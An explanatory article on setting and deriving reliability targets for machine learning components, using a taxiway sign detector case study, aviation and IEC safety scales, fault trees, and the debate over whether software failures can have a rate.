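# Pass-or-fail reliability targets for machine learning systems that fail in patterns

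## Reliability targets and the two kinds of failure

A reliability target is a stated upper limit on how often a system may fail. People who build aircraft, railways, nuclear plants and medical devices set this limit first, then approve a system for service only if tests and analysis support the claim that it stays under the limit. The method suits parts that wear out or break by chance. Engineers now want to apply it to machine learning, where a program gets its behaviour from example data. These programs tend instead to fail repeatedly on the same kinds of input.

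*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) works through one target in full. The system is an emergency braking aid for taxiing aircraft. A neural network (a program with a very large number of parameters set by training) looks for No Entry signs in each image from a forward-facing camera. A simple rule confirms a sign once the network has found it in at least 6 of 12 images, and this triggers a warning in the cockpit. The target is that the network and rule together fail to confirm a sign in fewer than 2 of every 10,000 taxi operations.

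A pass permits only limited use of the detector, as a backup in case pilots are distracted. They must still look for the signs themselves, and Pai leaves the automatic brakes out of the analysis. Other uses of the same kind of detector demand more. *Runway Sign Classifier* (Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues, 2023) describes three versions and grades each by the rigour its development requires, from D, the lowest grade used, up to A. A display that helps pilots notice signs gets a D, a monitor that raises a warning or applies the brakes gets a C, and a system that supports taxiing without a pilot gets a B or an A. The grading is partly a matter of judgement, since Dmitriev and colleagues put the cockpit warning in grade C, while Pai treats its loss as a failure of only minor severity. Both works are research case studies, and neither describes equipment in service.

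### What counts as a failure, and how often it happens

Electropedia, the online vocabulary of the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), defines failure as "loss of ability to perform as required", so there is no failure without a requirement. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Failures and Failure Classification*, give the example of a shutdown valve that must close within 15 seconds. A valve that takes 16 seconds has failed, even though it closes.

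A *demand* is one occasion on which the system has to do its job. For the valve, this is a command to close. For the sign detector, it is a taxi operation that passes a No Entry sign. The *oracle* is the procedure that decides whether an output counts as a failure. For the detector, this means comparing the network's output with labels on the test images. Pai counts a hit only when the network names the sign correctly and draws a correct box around it, so somebody has to decide how far off a box may be. Oracles can also overlook real failures and flag acceptable outputs, as Zhao (2026) points out in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*.

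The *operational profile* is the probability distribution of the demands and conditions that the system meets in use. A list of conditions is not enough. Dmitriev and colleagues require images from three American airports, in fair weather, rain, snow and fog, but an airline also needs to know how often its aircraft taxi in fog. With those frequencies in hand, the *probability of failure on demand* (PFD) is a weighted sum:

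PFD = Σ P(x) · F(x)

Here P(x) is the probability that the next demand is x, F(x) is 1 if the system fails on x and 0 if it does not, and the sum runs over all possible demands. Suppose a detector fails on every sign in fog at dusk and on nothing else. For an airline that encounters fog at dusk in 1 taxi operation out of 10,000, the PFD is 1 in 10,000, and the detector meets Pai's target. For an airline that encounters it in 1 out of 1,000, the PFD is ten times higher, which is five times the target. The network is the same in both cases, which is why Zhao holds that reliability belongs to a system together with a user.

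Some systems, such as cruise control, work continuously, so there are no separate demands to count. For these, engineers state a *failure rate*, the expected number of failures per hour, mile or other unit of operation.

A reliability claim also contains a second number, which readers often confuse with the first. Zhao gives an invented criterion for a customer-support chatbot: accept it only if the one-sided 95% upper confidence bound on the probability of a serious failure, per billing dispute, is below 2.5%. The 2.5% is the limit on the chatbot's failure probability, while the 95% means that the assessment method would give a bound that is too low at most 5% of the time. A detector with no failures in ten taxi operations and one with none in 100,000 both have an observed failure rate of zero, but only the longer record could support a claim that the true rate is below 2 in 10,000.

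### One record, several figures

The unit of a target can change how good a system looks. An invented record of 10,000 flights, with one taxi operation each, illustrates this. As Pai assumes, each flight lasts 4 hours and passes 2 No Entry signs, and the detector judges each sign on 12 images. In this invented record, each taxi operation takes 15 minutes. The network misses the sign in 24,000 images, and in one taxi operation it misses the sign in so many images that the rule fails to confirm it.

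| Unit | Failures | Exposure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image | 24,000 missed images | 240,000 images | 1,000 in 10,000 |
| Taxi operation | 1 unconfirmed sign | 10,000 operations | 1 in 10,000 |
| Hour of flight | 1 unconfirmed sign | 40,000 hours | 0.25 in 10,000 |
| Hour of taxiing | 1 unconfirmed sign | 2,500 hours | 4 in 10,000 |

Isolated misses do no harm because the rule needs only 6 hits in 12 images, so the detector can be reliable even when its image figure looks very poor. Pai calculates that the network may miss the sign in up to about 12.4% of images and still meet the target, and sets the requirement at 10% to leave a margin. That calculation treats the misses as independent. If the 24,000 misses in the table came in blocks of 12 that each covered a whole sign, the detector would miss 2,000 signs at the same 10% miss rate.

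The two hourly figures differ by a factor of sixteen only because one of them counts the hours in the air, when the detector is not in use. A sensible unit matches the system's task. In *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems*, Durand, Dubois and Moss (2023) give a notional limit of 1 failure in 10,000 approaches for a network that finds the runway during landing. In practice, one system often needs several units. The limit on Pai's whole warning function is 1 in 1,000 per flight hour, which follows from the severity of the failure, while the detector has a limit per taxi operation and the network has a limit per image. Every conversion between these units depends on assumptions about how the system is used and how its misses are distributed.

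### A worn relay and a missing date

A relay is an electrical switch with moving contacts, which wear until the relay no longer closes. Two relays from the same box, doing the same work, will usually fail at different times that nobody can predict. This is a *random failure*, which the ILO Encyclopaedia describes as wear and tear that occurs randomly in time.

On 29 February 2024, self-service fuel pumps across New Zealand stopped taking payment. According to Reuters' *'Leap year glitch' shuts some New Zealand fuel pumps* (2024), the stations belonged to several competing companies but used payment software from one supplier, Invenco. UPI (2024) reported that dozens of pumps were out for several hours because the systems were not programmed to accept 29 February as a valid date. No part had worn out; the fault was already in the software and caused the failure when that date arrived.

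A *systematic failure* is one "related in a deterministic way to a certain cause", which only a change to the design, the manufacturing process, the procedures or the like can eliminate. Electropedia's *systematic failure* (2014) takes this definition from IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems. Electropedia's *systematic failure* (2015) adds a practical test, which is whether deliberately applying the same conditions reproduces the failure. Some reproducible failures are not systematic, so the test can only rule out a systematic failure, not confirm one. Systematic failures are not limited to software. Lundteigen and Rausand include a valve installed the wrong way round and a gas detector left with its protective covering on after commissioning.

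The first difference between the two kinds of failure is how they are repaired. A technician can fix a worn relay by replacing it with another of the same design, which will eventually wear out too. A new payment terminal running the old software would have rejected 29 February just as the old terminal did. Someone has to change the program, but if the change is correct, that fault should in theory never recur.

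Spare units help against wear. If a relay fails on 1 demand in 1,000, it and a spare relay will both fail on about 1 demand in 1,000,000, provided that nothing they share, such as a damp cabinet, damages both. But if a program has a fault that makes it fail on a certain date, a second copy adds no protection on that date. Lundteigen and Rausand note that a systematic fault present in several channels produces a *common-cause failure*, in which supposedly separate parts fail for the same reason.

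The contrast is clearer in a large fleet. A thousand relays fail at different times over the years, so the maintenance crew can replace them one by one and learn from the early cases. A thousand copies of the date program run without fault for 1,460 days and then all fail on the next. The average of 1 bad day in 1,461 is correct, but on any given day either every copy works or every copy fails. Engineers dispute whether such a figure should be called a failure rate. An advantage of identical copies is that one fix works for all of them. Invenco had its fix ready the same day and only needed to install it on the pumps.

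### Where a trained program's answers come from

The sign detector's developers trained it by *supervised learning*. They collected images, labeled each with the correct answer, and ran an algorithm that adjusted the network's parameters until its outputs matched the labels well. The labeled images are the *training data*. Nobody wrote a rule for what a No Entry sign looks like, so there is no line of code to inspect when the network misses one.

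Good results on the training data prove little, since a network could in principle store the answers to those images and be useless on any others. Developers therefore hold back some labelled images as *test data* to measure *generalisation*, the ability to give correct outputs for inputs that were not in the training data. Durand and colleagues want a separate team to keep this set, which they also call the certification set, so that the developers never see it. The set should also represent the conditions of real use, they argue, because otherwise a good score is weak evidence of how the network will perform in service.

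Once its parameters are fixed after training, an image classifier of this kind always gives the same output for the same image. Pai concludes that the network is systematically right or systematically wrong on each input. Its errors are therefore much more like the missing date than the worn relay. A second computer running the same network will miss the same signs, and the fix is to change the network or the system around it. The comparison is limited, though, because a camera on a moving aircraft almost never delivers the same pixels twice. In practice, much depends on whether the network also fails on *similar* images.

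Language models, the programs behind chatbots, add an element of chance. The model computes a probability for each possible next fragment of text, and the software around it commonly draws one at random, repeating this until the answer is complete. The same question can therefore get a correct answer one time and a wrong one the next. In the formula for the PFD, F(x) is then a probability between 0 and 1 for each question, rather than one of those two values. Training and settings fix the probabilities, and wear has no effect on them. A question that goes wrong nine times in ten will keep doing so for every user who asks it in the same words and context, until somebody changes the model or the service around it.

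### Accuracy, safety and security

Developers usually report *average accuracy*, the share of correct answers on a test collection or benchmark. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, regard this as a measure of capability and say a reliability claim also needs a definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions, and documented evidence. The mix of questions alone can change average accuracy considerably. Zhao cites results in which GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, scored 90.9% on one reading-comprehension test and 55.2% on another. A user whose work resembles the easier test 90% of the time and the harder test 10% of the time would see about 87% correct answers, and a user with the opposite mix would see about 59%.

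The definition of failure matters as much. Pan and colleagues would count a correct answer based on invalid reasoning as a failure. They would count it as a success when a system detects that its reasoning is incomplete and hands the case to a person. An ordinary accuracy score would count the first case as a success and the second as a failure.

The IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (1998) defines *safety* as "freedom from unacceptable risk", where risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. The New Zealand pumps were unreliable that Thursday, but a pump that will not sell petrol endangers hardly anyone. A reliable system can also be unsafe. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes systems that operate exactly as intended and still cause danger, because they meet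 a situation their designers did not equip them to handle.

*Security* is protection against threats, including people who want the system to fail. A PFD weights each input by how often it occurs in normal use. An attacker who finds one input that the detector fails on can present it every time, so a PFD of 1 in 10,000 does not limit how often the detector fails under attack.

A *memorisation-like failure* is a wrong or forbidden output that reproduces something stored from training when the input calls for something else. For example, a user changes one decisive detail of a famous riddle, and a language model recites the answer to the original.

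## How a tolerable level of harm becomes a number for one component

Engineers derive a limit like Pai's 2 missed signs in 10,000 taxi operations from the harm that a failure could do, not from measurements of the detector, and ideally they do so before anyone trains a network. The National Academies say that engineers usually find the hazards, judge how likely and how serious each one is, choose safeguards, and then write down how well and how reliably each safeguard must perform.

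### Naming the hazard and grading it

A *hazard* is a condition that can lead to harm. Pai starts from two hazards that the warning should help to prevent. The aircraft might enter a prohibited area, such as a one-way taxiway from the wrong end, or it might leave the surfaces built for aircraft and roll onto a road. The warning function can contribute to these hazards if it stops working without the crew noticing. It can also contribute if it keeps working but gives the wrong output, either no alarm at a real sign or an alarm where there is no sign.

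Engineers then grade each failure by its worst credible effect. Pai grades both failures as minor, the class for "a slight reduction of functional capabilities or safety margins". The grade is this low because the warning, which is meant to keep the aircraft off a road, only backs up the pilot. Without a pilot, the grade would be higher. For large aeroplanes, each step up the scale cuts the permitted frequency of a failure by a factor of 100.

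### The official scales

Aviation regulators and the IEC assign numbers to their grades. The table gives these as powers of ten, so 10⁻³ is 1 in 1,000 and 10⁻⁹ is 1 in a billion. The aviation figures apply to large aeroplanes; some small aeroplanes have looser limits in the more severe classes. IEC 61508 grades protective functions, such as the automatic closing of a valve, by *safety integrity level* (SIL), and its figures cover only dangerous failures.

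| Scale | Grade | Per demand | Per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil aviation | Minor: slight loss of safety margin | – | 10⁻³ or less |
| Civil aviation | Major: significant loss of safety margin, possibly injuries | – | 10⁻⁵ or less |
| Civil aviation | Hazardous: large loss of safety margin, a few serious or fatal injuries | – | 10⁻⁷ or less |
| Civil aviation | Catastrophic: many deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | – | 10⁻⁹ or less |
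| IEC 61508 | SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| IEC 61508 | SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| IEC 61508 | SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| IEC 61508 | SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |
| EU, automated driving | Indicative criterion: deaths | – | 10⁻⁷ |

The demand column of IEC 61508 is for functions that must act no more than once a year, and the hourly column is for those that must act more often. The level depends on how much risk the function has to remove. Suppose a tank would overflow dangerously once in 10 years without protection, and its operator will tolerate one overflow in 5,000 years. The shut-off function may then fail on at most 1 demand in 500, a PFD of 2 × 10⁻³, which lies in SIL 2.

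The figure 10⁻⁷ appears in all three schemes but means something different in each. In aviation, it limits how often a particular hazardous failure may occur on one aircraft. In IEC 61508, it is the boundary between SIL 2 and SIL 3 and refers to dangerous failures of one protective function, whether or not anyone is hurt. In the European rules, it refers to deaths. Meeting the figure under one scheme therefore does not show compliance with another.

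The European figure also has a weaker status than the others. It comes from a footnote in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which sets the approval rules for fully automated vehicles. The footnote gives 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation as a criterion that "could be considered", and manufacturers may use other metrics if they can justify them. Ciuffo, Dona and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426*, stress that the figure is only an example. The law requires the absence of unreasonable risk, defined as a higher overall risk than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations.

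*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* amended these rules in March 2026 but did not change the footnote. Its main subject is automated valet parking, where the car parks itself at very low speed. Approved driverless vehicles had been limited to 1,500 registrations per vehicle type per year, and the European Commission is lifting that cap for valet parking first. In exchange, valet systems must meet extra technical requirements and pass selected test scenarios.

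### Where a tolerable figure comes from

Past accidents are the most common starting point for justifying the numbers in the table. For aviation's 10⁻⁹, the official guidance for large aeroplanes starts from a record of about one serious accident per million flight hours, with about a tenth of those accidents caused by aircraft systems. It says new designs should do no worse, which leaves 10⁻⁷ per hour for all system failures together. The guidance then assumes that an aircraft has about 100 possible failures that could be catastrophic and gives each an equal share, 10⁻⁹. The limit therefore depends on a chosen round number as well as on the observed accident rate. Assuming 1,000 possible failures would have made it ten times stricter.

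A historical accident rate should also come from traffic similar to the service being assessed. The European 10⁻⁷ draws on accidents involving buses, coaches, trucks and cars across the EU. Ciuffo and colleagues suggest instead comparing a driverless shuttle with a bus, a robotaxi with a taxi, and automated freight between two depots with a truck. DGITM (2022), a directorate of the French transport ministry, has extracted such reference rates from the national accident database, with separate figures for categories such as urban public transport outside the Paris region. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) wanted the regulation to require recent data for the specific area and service, and warned against using decades-old national averages to judge a valet parking system. That objection seems right, since a car moving slowly through a garage has little in common with the traffic behind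 those averages. Narrower categories are more relevant, but they contain fewer accidents, so their rates are less certain.

The second justification, used in the United Nations rules on automated driving, is parity with a competent human. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* quotes the central principle of the January 2026 draft, that a system must be free from unreasonable risk and perform at least as well as "a competent and careful human driver". A UN vehicle standards forum adopted the final rules on 24 June 2026, and UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) calls them the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving. According to WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026), manufacturers must have audited safety management, use credible test tools, show that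 their system poses no unreasonable risk, and keep monitoring it on the road. The report mentions no numerical limit. WAM expected the rules to take effect about a month after the vote, but a machine-written summary accompanying The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) gives January 2027.

Matching a careful driver is a stricter target than matching the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or speeding. But accident statistics rarely separate careful drivers from the rest. Suppose careful drivers account for 80% of driving hours and 40% of deaths. Their death rate is then half the average, so a manufacturer that started from 10⁻⁷ would have to aim for 5 × 10⁻⁸. A different guess about the 40% would change the target. Ciuffo and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest a more ambitious threshold to make up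 for the missing data, but they let the manufacturer decide how much more ambitious it should be.

British safety law takes a third approach, which requires risk to be reduced as far as is reasonably practicable. Whoever creates a risk must keep adding precautions until the next one would cost grossly more than its safety benefit is worth. Britain's Health and Safety Executive, the workplace safety regulator, treats a 1 in 10,000 chance of death per year as about the most that an activity may impose on a member of the public, and 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Between those two levels, whoever creates the risk must keep reducing it even after meeting a numerical target. A detector that misses 1 sign in 10,000 satisfies Pai's limit, but the developer would still have to add a few thousand training images of signs in fog if doing so would halve that rate at little cost.

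This principle never rewards a developer for stopping at the limit, and it works even where accident data are thin, as they usually are for new technology. But two honest assessors can disagree about what counts as grossly disproportionate, and no test on the finished system will settle the disagreement. The European regulation in effect combines all three approaches by directing manufacturers to consider accident data, the performance of careful drivers, and the state of the art in technology.

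### Dividing the limit with a fault tree

Engineers use a *fault tree* to divide the limit for a whole function among its parts. This diagram starts with the unwanted event at the top and works down to its possible causes, with gates showing how the causes combine. At an OR gate, any one cause is enough, so their probabilities roughly add if they are small. At an AND gate, all the causes must occur together, so their probabilities multiply if the causes are independent, as with the relay and its spare.

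The top event in Pai's tree is a wrong warning. It can arise in the cockpit warning system, in the controller that decides when to send a warning, or in the sign detector that feeds the controller. The detector can fail by confirming a sign that is not there or by not confirming one that is. The tree has no AND gate here because there is no second detector. Pai calls this a single-channel design, in which the whole function fails if any element fails. All the elements must therefore share one budget, which makes the limit on each stricter than it would be with a backup.

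The minor grade allows 10⁻³ failures per flight hour, or 4 failures in 1,000 flights of 4 hours each. Pai divides this budget as an earlier case study did, giving missed signs a tenth of the total, or 4 failures in 10,000 flights. The aircraft passes 2 signs on an average flight, so Pai halves the figure to 2 in 10,000. This is strictly a limit per sign. Pai states it as a limit per taxi operation, which is equivalent if the aircraft passes one sign on its way to the runway and one on its way back.

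The one-tenth share is a design choice. A designer with a very reliable cockpit display could give the detector a larger share, and Pai notes that a different division would change the requirements but not the method. Including the network in the tree at all is more contentious, because aviation practice excludes ordinary software errors from these calculations.

### From missed signs to missed images

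The network's developers train and test on single images, so they need a limit for single images. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has published a concept paper on machine learning, which it describes as neither definitive nor detailed guidance. Pai finds no explanation there of how to convert a limit on a system into a limit on a network, and tries to provide one with a derivation.

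The calculation begins with the number of images. The aircraft taxis at up to 30 knots, about 15.4 metres per second, and the detector has to work from at most 85 metres away. The aircraft covers 46 metres in the 3 seconds the pilot needs to react, and another 20 while braking at 6 metres per second squared. This leaves about 19 metres, or 1.2 seconds, for finding the sign. In Pai's design, the network judges 12 images in that time. Since the rule needs 6 hits, in any order, the system misses a sign when the network misses it in 7 or more images.

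Let *p* be the probability that the network misses the sign in one image. Pai assumes that *p* is the same for all 12 images and that the images are independent, so a miss in one makes a miss in the next neither more nor less likely. The number of misses then follows the *binomial distribution*, which also describes the number of heads in a series of coin tosses:

P(sign missed) = Σ C(12, m) · pᵐ · (1 − p)¹²⁻ᵐ, for m = 7 to 12

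Here m is the number of missed images and C(12, m) is the number of ways to choose m images out of 12. If p = 10% and m = 7, the probability of missing 7 particular images but not the other 5 is 0.1⁷ × 0.9⁵, or about 5.9 in 100 million. There are 792 ways to choose the 7 images, so the probability of exactly 7 misses is about 4.7 in 100,000. Exactly 8 misses add 0.3 in 100,000, and 9 or more add almost nothing. The probability of 7 or more misses is therefore about 5 in 100,000, a quarter of the limit.

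The voting rule turns a mediocre network into a good detector, but the result is very sensitive to the miss rate:

| Images missed | Signs missed, per 10,000 | Limit of 2 per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.005 | met |
| 10% | 0.5 | met |
| 12.4% | 2 | just reached |
| 15% | 6.7 | exceeded |
| 20% | 39 | exceeded |

Doubling the image miss rate from 10% to 20% multiplies the number of missed signs by nearly 80, which is why Pai's 10% requirement leaves a margin below the break-even value.

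The network could miss about 17% of images and still meet the limit if the voting threshold were 5 hits, but only about 8% if it were 7. The earlier case study chose 5 hits and a miss rate of up to 19%, using an approximation that Pai considers poorly justified. For that combination, the exact formula gives about 4 missed signs in 10,000, twice the limit.

Another of Pai's requirements limits the share of missed images per sign to 18.7%, which is the expected share plus one standard deviation. That allows at most 2 misses in 12 images. Yet a network with a 10% miss rate would miss 3 or more images on about 11% of signs, even if its misses were independent. If the requirement applies to every sign, it would fail a detector that comfortably meets the safety target.

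The derivation depends on independence, and Pai acknowledges that the images are not independent. They come from one camera within about a second and show the same sign in the same light. Pai's defence is that the assumption serves only to set the requirements. Testers must then check the system on realistic image sequences, in which misses may well cluster, against both the limit on missed signs and the limit on missed images. This defence is fair but limited, because only the limit on missed signs follows from the safety assessment alone. The 10% limit on missed images also depends on the independence assumption, so a developer who tests only single images has not shown that the system meets its target.

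### What a single threshold leaves out

Pai's calculation covers only taxi operations in which a No Entry sign is present, so it ignores false alarms. Pai admits that this makes the requirements more optimistic than they should be. A detector that mistook every red sign at the airport for a No Entry sign could meet all the requirements, but pilots would soon ignore it. Lowering the detection threshold reduces missed signs but increases false alarms. Suppose the network misses 10% of real signs and reports a sign in 10% of images that contain none, with errors independent from image to image. With a threshold of 6 hits, it raises a false alarm on about 5 in 10,000 sets of 12 images. Lowering the threshold to 3 cuts missed signs to about 5 in a billion, a large improvement by Pai's measure, but raises false alarms to 11 in 100.

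A count of failures also treats them all alike. A missed sign is one failure whether the taxiway behind it is empty or another aircraft is coming the other way. The severity grade accounts for this only roughly, because it is based on the worst credible case for every failure. Counting deaths is closer to what people care about, but the European criterion leaves out injuries, and the choice of unit still matters. Ciuffo and colleagues would also accept fatal accidents per hour, which would count a bus crash that kills 20 people once, while deaths per hour would count it 20 times.

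A fixed rate also permits more total harm as a fleet grows. At 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour, 1,500 vehicles that each drive 12 hours a day would cause about 2 deaths in 3 years, and 100,000 vehicles would cause about 44 deaths every year. Each passenger is as safe as before, but a regulator who found 2 deaths in 3 years tolerable may not accept 44 a year.

An average also doesn't show who gets hurt. Suppose human taxi drivers cause 10 deaths per 100 million hours, 8 of passengers and 2 of pedestrians, while a robotaxi causes 8 deaths, 2 of passengers and 6 of pedestrians. The robotaxi's total is a fifth lower and beats the 10⁻⁷ criterion, but pedestrians, who never chose to ride in it, die three times as often. The European definition of unreasonable risk refers to the overall level for occupants and other road users together, so the robotaxi could pass under that wording.

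## Whether a systematic failure can have a failure rate

Pai's fault tree includes a probability that the neural network will miss a sign. Aircraft fault trees ordinarily include no such probability for software. According to EASA, the usual practice assumes that only hardware fails at random, so assessors count the reliability of the computer and its input data, but not of the program. Instead, the program's developers must meet a required level of rigour. Engineers have debated this practice for decades, and machine learning has renewed the debate.

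### Rigour in place of a number

In civil aviation, a program's *development assurance level*, from A down to E, is set by the severity of the worst failure the program could contribute to. DO-178C, the software standard that the American body RTCA published in 2011, lists objectives for each level.

| Level | Worst effect | Objectives | Code that the tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | Every statement and every outcome of each decision, with each condition shown to affect its decision by itself |
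| B | Hazardous | 69 | Every statement and every outcome of each decision |
| C | Major | 62 | Every statement |
| D | Minor | 26 | No set amount |
| E | None | 0 | No set amount |

Most of the objectives require evidence that another engineer can check. Developers write down what the software must do, derive the design and code from those requirements, and test the result against them. At the higher levels, they also trace the code back to the requirements, and people other than the author do more of the checking. If the tests never run a line of code, either a test is missing or the line should not be there.

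Similarly, the software part of IEC 61508 lists techniques, such as examining code without running it, and grades each from "highly recommended" to "not recommended" for each SIL. Engineers compare calculated random hardware failures with the SIL's numerical limits, but for software they apply the listed techniques.

Meeting DO-178C's objectives does not establish how often software will fail. DO-178C states that a software level "does not imply the assignment of a failure rate for that software". A level C program may be used alongside hardware that is limited to 10⁻⁵ failures per hour. Its developers have met 62 objectives, but nobody has shown that the program fails that rarely. The objectives also largely take the system's requirements as given, and those requirements can be wrong. In 1993 an Airbus A320 overran the runway at Warsaw partly because its spoilers and thrust reversers deployed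 late. The software had waited for weight on both main landing gear legs, as the requirements specified.

*The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) illustrates how the lack of a failure rate for software can distort a design. Suppose a function fails if a program and a mechanical part both fail, or if a third part fails. The mechanical part fails 1 time in 100 and the third part 1 time in 100,000. Analysts commonly enter an implausibly small figure for the program, such as 10⁻³¹. Practically all the risk then seems to come from the third part, so the designers work on that. But if the program fails 1 time in 100, it and the mechanical part fail together about 1 time in 10,000. That is ten times as often as the third part fails, so making the third part perfect would remove only 9% of the risk.

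### The case for a rate

People who want a failure rate for software accept that its failures are systematic. They argue that a rate still makes sense because the next input can vary even though the program stays the same.

The usual model is an urn of balls, each representing a demand that the system might meet, with more balls for more common demands. A ball is black if the program fails on that demand. The colours never change, but nobody knows which ball will be drawn next. The chance of drawing a black ball is the share of balls that are black. This is the PFD, the sum of the operational probabilities of all the inputs on which the program fails. *Software, the Urn Model, and Failure*, a 2017 chapter by the safety specialist Peter Ladkin, traces this view back more than forty years and notes its use in assessing protection software for British nuclear power plants.

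A camera can deliver far too many different images to list one by one, so it is easier to group them into types:

PFD = Σ w · f

Here w is the share of demands that belong to a type, f is the share of that type on which the system fails, and the sum runs over all types. The next table applies this to an invented sign detector and two invented airlines. Misses are per 10,000 signs.

| Conditions | Missed in these conditions | Share of signs, southern airline | Misses added | Share of signs, northern airline | Misses added |
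|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry daylight | 0.5 | 70% | 0.35 | 40% | 0.2 |
| Night | 1 | 20% | 0.2 | 30% | 0.3 |
| Rain | 2 | 9.9% | 0.2 | 20% | 0.4 |
| Snow | 50 | 0.1% | 0.05 | 10% | 5 |
| All | | 100% | 0.8 | 100% | 5.9 |

The southern airline meets Pai's limit of 2 in 10,000, while the northern one exceeds it almost threefold, although both use the same network. The calculation assumes that snow looks much the same at both airlines' airports. If snow drifts over the signs in the north but melts on landing in the south, "snow" is too broad a type.

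*Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process* (Ladkin, 2022) sets out when such a rate is legitimate. Its model is the *Bernoulli process*, a series of trials that behaves like repeated tosses of one coin. The analyst must first define a trial, including the software's starting state and the two possible outcomes. The probability of failure must be the same in every trial, and no trial may depend on earlier ones. Ladkin's example is a device that shuts down a nuclear reactor when a warning signal stays high for a set time. After each shutdown command, the device resets its whole memory to zero, so every trial starts from the same state. For the sign detector, one approach to one sign could serve as a trial, provided the voting rule discards its images of the previous sign.

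Failures can have a long-run average rate without being independent. If snow comes in week-long spells, the northern airline's misses will bunch together in those weeks, but its long-run average will still be 5.9 in 10,000. Independence becomes essential when someone estimates the average from a limited number of trials.

### Hidden inputs and changing conditions

Daniels and Tudor (2022) reject the coin-tossing model for most software in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*. In their view, a program has a reliability of either 1 or 0. Ladkin's paper is a direct reply, and he objects to the idea that a probability is a property of the program. He sees it as a description, good or bad, that people apply to a program in a specified use.

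Daniels and Tudor describe, for example, a program with a counter that returns to zero after 65,535 runs and then causes a wrong output. Anyone who had watched 65,535 successes would feel confident, but the next run would fail. Ladkin answers that these runs were never proper trials, because each one started from a different counter value. That is correct, but it restricts the method to software that somebody can reset. A million copies that each run for an hour will never reveal a counter that overflows in the second hour, whereas one copy running for a million hours will, so Daniels and Tudor think it matters which experiment a tester runs. Ladkin sees no relevant difference, and he is right only if the software is reset before every trial. Littlewood (2015), who also defends software failure rates, granted in *Software reliability (or whatever you would prefer to call it)* that some very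 complex processes do not seem suited to such simple models.

Daniels and Tudor's leap-year example is stronger. A program with the same fault as the New Zealand fuel pumps runs without failure for 35,040 hours, from 1 March 2016 to 28 February 2020, and fails the next day. Ladkin replies that those hours never justified any confidence about 29 February. The date is an input to the program, and every future date lies outside the range observed so far.

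This reply keeps the mathematics valid but requires the analyst to know every input that affects the program. Ladkin admits that this is hard in practice and retells an experiment in which a ship sailed through an area of the North Sea where GPS signals were jammed. The ship's radar stopped working. Its manufacturer said that the radar did not use GPS, but one small component relied on GPS time signals. With ordinary software, engineers can sometimes separate the part that depends on the date and check it by analysis. They can rarely do this with a neural network, because nobody chose which features of an image it responds to. It might depend on the colour of the concrete behind the sign.

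The two sides also cite opposing examples of reused software. Ladkin describes a colleague whose company makes industrial sensors that have had no software-caused failures in decades. The software is older than the current IEC 61508, so the standard nominally requires the company to rewrite it before using the sensors in a new safety-critical application. The rewrite would replace a program that has an excellent record with one that has almost none. Daniels and Tudor point to the Ariane 5 rocket, which was lost because software that had worked on Ariane 4 met different flight conditions. The weighted sum is consistent with both examples. The sensors' record is good evidence as long as they receive the same mix of inputs in the new application, and on Ariane 5 the mix was different.

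A few new winter routes could be enough to put the southern airline over the limit. If snow rises from 0.1% to 3% of its signs, at the expense of dry daylight, its failure rate rises from 0.8 to 2.2 in 10,000. An analyst who knew only that the share of snow lay between those two values would have to report the whole range of failure rates. Ashmore suggests testing with several plausible input distributions when nobody is sure of the right one, but this helps only with distributions that somebody has thought of.

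Not knowing *which* inputs fail seems a lesser problem, because one can estimate the share of black balls in an urn from a sample without seeing most of them. One can even test a very small program on every input. Ashmore's team ran 320 tests per second on each processor core. At that speed, a 32-core computer would need under four hours to try all 134 million combinations of three 8-bit numbers and three on-off flags. This would settle F(x) for every input and leave only the operational profile in doubt. Nobody will ever do this for a sign detector, because even an image of 100 by 100 grey pixels has more than 10²⁴⁰⁰⁰ possible values.

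The problem returns when conditions change. Someone with the whole table can work out the northern airline's rate, but someone who knows only the southern airline's total of 0.8 cannot. Critics of software failure rates are right to distrust a single figure taken from one user and applied to another. The remedy is to record where the failures occurred, which takes more measurement.

### Counting failures or removing their causes

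Khlaaf (2023) argues in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* that methods designed for random hardware failures do not help to uncover the design problems behind systematic ones, and that measuring software with these methods is technically infeasible. Hardware engineers can look up how often a component breaks and how long a repair takes, but no such record exists for a race condition, in which two parts of a program interfere with each other by using the same variable at the wrong moment. Engineers need to find the race condition and remove it.

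The worry about lost effort is realistic. The southern airline passes comfortably with a detector that misses 1 sign in every 200 in snow, and its total of 0.8 in 10,000 gives nobody a reason to investigate. But the itemised table also supports counting these failures, because it shows that snow causes 85% of the northern airline's misses, so its engineers know where to start. For the southern airline, removing every snow failure would lower the rate by only about 6%. Ashmore's fault tree shows that leaving the number out also misdirects effort across a whole system.

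Even Khlaaf's own framework needs an estimate of how often a hazard will occur, because it ranks hazards by combining their severity with their probability. Her example of a biased language model falls in the "occasional" band, between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10. She says that how to find such probabilities for AI systems is an open problem outside the scope of her paper. Her objection is therefore a good reason not to use failure counts to discover hazards, but a weaker reason not to estimate how often a known hazard will occur.

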